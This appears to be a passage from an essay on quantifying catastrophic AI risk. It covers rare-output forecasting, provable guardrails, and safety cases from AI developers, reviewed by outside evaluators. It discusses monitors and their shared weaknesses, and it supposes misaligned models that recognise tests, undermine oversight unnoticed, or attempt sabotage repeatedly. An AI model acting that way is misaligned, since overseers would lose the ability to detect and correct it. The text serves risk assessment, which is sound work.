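Unlike with cars, a developer can calculate the probability of a specific failure without waiting for it to appear, because a language model's own numbers give the probability of any particular output for a given prompt. This is useful for rare outputs, which plain sampling can't measure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that random samples can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, since both nearly always produce a count of zero. In its tests on small models and outputs about one word long, searching for prompts that trigger the output and then reweighting worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal scores, and both methods beat plain sampling.

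Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate across prompts. They estimate each test prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour, and use only the highest values. If p is the highest value among n prompts, −ln(−ln p) tends to rise linearly with ln n. Equivalently, if p is written as 10^−k, each tenfold increase in n tends to divide k by the same factor.

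Suppose the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁹ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁶ among 1,000. If the exponent keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the forecast for the worst of 10,000 prompts is 10⁻⁴, and for the worst of a million it is about 1.7%. A developer could therefore expect failures in wide use even if testing produced none.

Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict dangerous chemistry advice and power-seeking actions over up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. A developer with ten thousand test prompts could then forecast for ten million queries, but a deployed model may receive billions. The forecast also requires that test prompts come from the same source as real ones and that the tail of the distribution keeps its shape beyond the tested range. The second requirement was also the weak point of extrapolating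 from near misses on the road.

Newer methods try to measure the tail directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts multilevel splitting to language models. Text can't change by tiny steps, so the method makes small changes to the model's internal activations instead. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests the related task of producing realistic examples of a rare behaviour on demand, using simple stand-ins such as profanity. No method it evaluated was both efficient and faithful to the model's real behaviour, and no earlier training method beat the baseline of collecting real examples by brute force and training on them. Brute force is least practical when the behaviour is very rare.

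This method of estimating a failure rate has been taken further by experiment than any other, but it estimates the probability of a particular kind of output. A loss of control would probably require thousands of actions in a situation that was not in the test set. A model that recognised the test could also produce rare failures at a different rate in real use.

### Bounds from mathematics

Mathematicians have tried to avoid sampling altogether by designing provably cautious agents. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen and Hutter describe an agent that assigns probabilities to many possible models of the world. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability passes a threshold, then chooses the plan whose worst result across these models is best. It can also defer to a mentor, such as a human. If the threshold is high enough, then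 with probability at least 1 − δ the agent never causes an unprecedented kind of event. It eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero.

The designers don't have to list the disasters in advance. But the proof assumes that the agent's models include a correct model of the world, and it applies to an idealised agent that no real computer could run. The mentor also has to be safe, because anything the mentor causes becomes a precedent.

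*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that estimates an upper bound on the probability of harm before each action and blocks the action if the bound is too high. In Bayesian updating, if the true hypothesis starts with probability w, then with probability at least 1 − δ its probability never falls below δw, however much data arrives. The guardrail can therefore use the highest probability of harm predicted by any hypothesis whose probability has not fallen below δw.

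Suppose w is one in a million. If δ is 1%, the guardrail has to consider every hypothesis with a probability above 10⁻⁸. To meet a total limit of 10⁻⁸, δ can't exceed 10⁻⁸, so the cutoff falls to 10⁻¹⁴. A great many strange hypotheses remain above that cutoff. One might fit all observations so far but predict that some untried action would kill everyone. No data can count against it until somebody tries the action, so the guardrail would have to block the action indefinitely.

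Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out a broader programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in the model, or bounds the chance that it doesn't. Like the proof behind Mobileye's driving rules, this guarantee depends on the model. A world model for a chemical plant seems feasible, but it is much harder to imagine one that covers how billions of people would react to a persuasive machine, or a formal definition of harm to them. Wasil and colleagues found few formal guarantees for leading AI models in 2024, and the most common research problem was proving that a small change to the input doesn't alter the output.

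All three approaches can produce a bound as small as anyone likes, but only if their assumptions hold. The overall chance of catastrophe satisfies

P(catastrophe) ≤ P(an assumption is false) + bound from the proof

If engineers are 99% sure of the assumptions behind a proof that bounds the probability of catastrophe at 10⁻⁸, the total probability of catastrophe can still be as high as about 1%. Reducing the chance that the assumptions are wrong to 10⁻⁸ would need evidence about the world that no one has. Proof still helps, because experts can examine a stated assumption and repair it.

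### What safety cases offer instead

AI companies have started to write safety cases, the structured arguments that the UN now requires for automated vehicles. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documents before any leading reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

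OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes the company's practice. During research, models run in sandboxes without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A model needs a review before staff can use it and another before release, with monitoring at each stage. These safeguards don't yield a probability, and they share weaknesses because developers typically use one advanced model to monitor another, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), an OpenAI study, calls monitorability "a core pillar" of the company's safety cases but predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

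Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) comes closer to a calculation. It breaks the risk from misaligned models into parts and argues that each part is small, but it grades them in words. Severe misalignment that is both unknown and present across most situations is "very unlikely", for example, and harm from unknown misalignment of this pervasive kind is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Suppose those phrases mean at most 5% and at least 60%. The product is then

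0.05 × 0.4 = 2%

The percentages are invented, and the true risk would be lower if the models are too weak to cause a catastrophe. But 2% is two million times Russell's annual limit, and no plausible reading of the words would give a figure as low as that limit.

The parts aren't independent either, because much of the argument relies on the first claim, that the models probably can't undermine oversight unnoticed. If that claim is wrong, the lack of observed sabotage no longer shows that sabotage is rare. Anthropic also argues that a misaligned model would usually attempt harm several times, so monitors would have several chances to catch it. If monitors caught half of all attempts independently, they would miss all ten of ten attempts in only about one case in 1,000. But a single successful attempt is enough to cause irreversible harm. Anthropic addresses such threats in a separate claim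 and again concludes that harm is "likely to be mitigated".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

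Outsiders often can't check the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that safety standards can't develop out of opaque judgments, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Khlaaf and Myers West make the more basic objection that developers rarely specify exactly what a general-purpose model is for. Without a stated use, the evidence in a safety case has nothing definite to support.

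The best argument available today is probably that models have limited ability, but it weakens as models become more capable. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, notes that Anthropic had raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.
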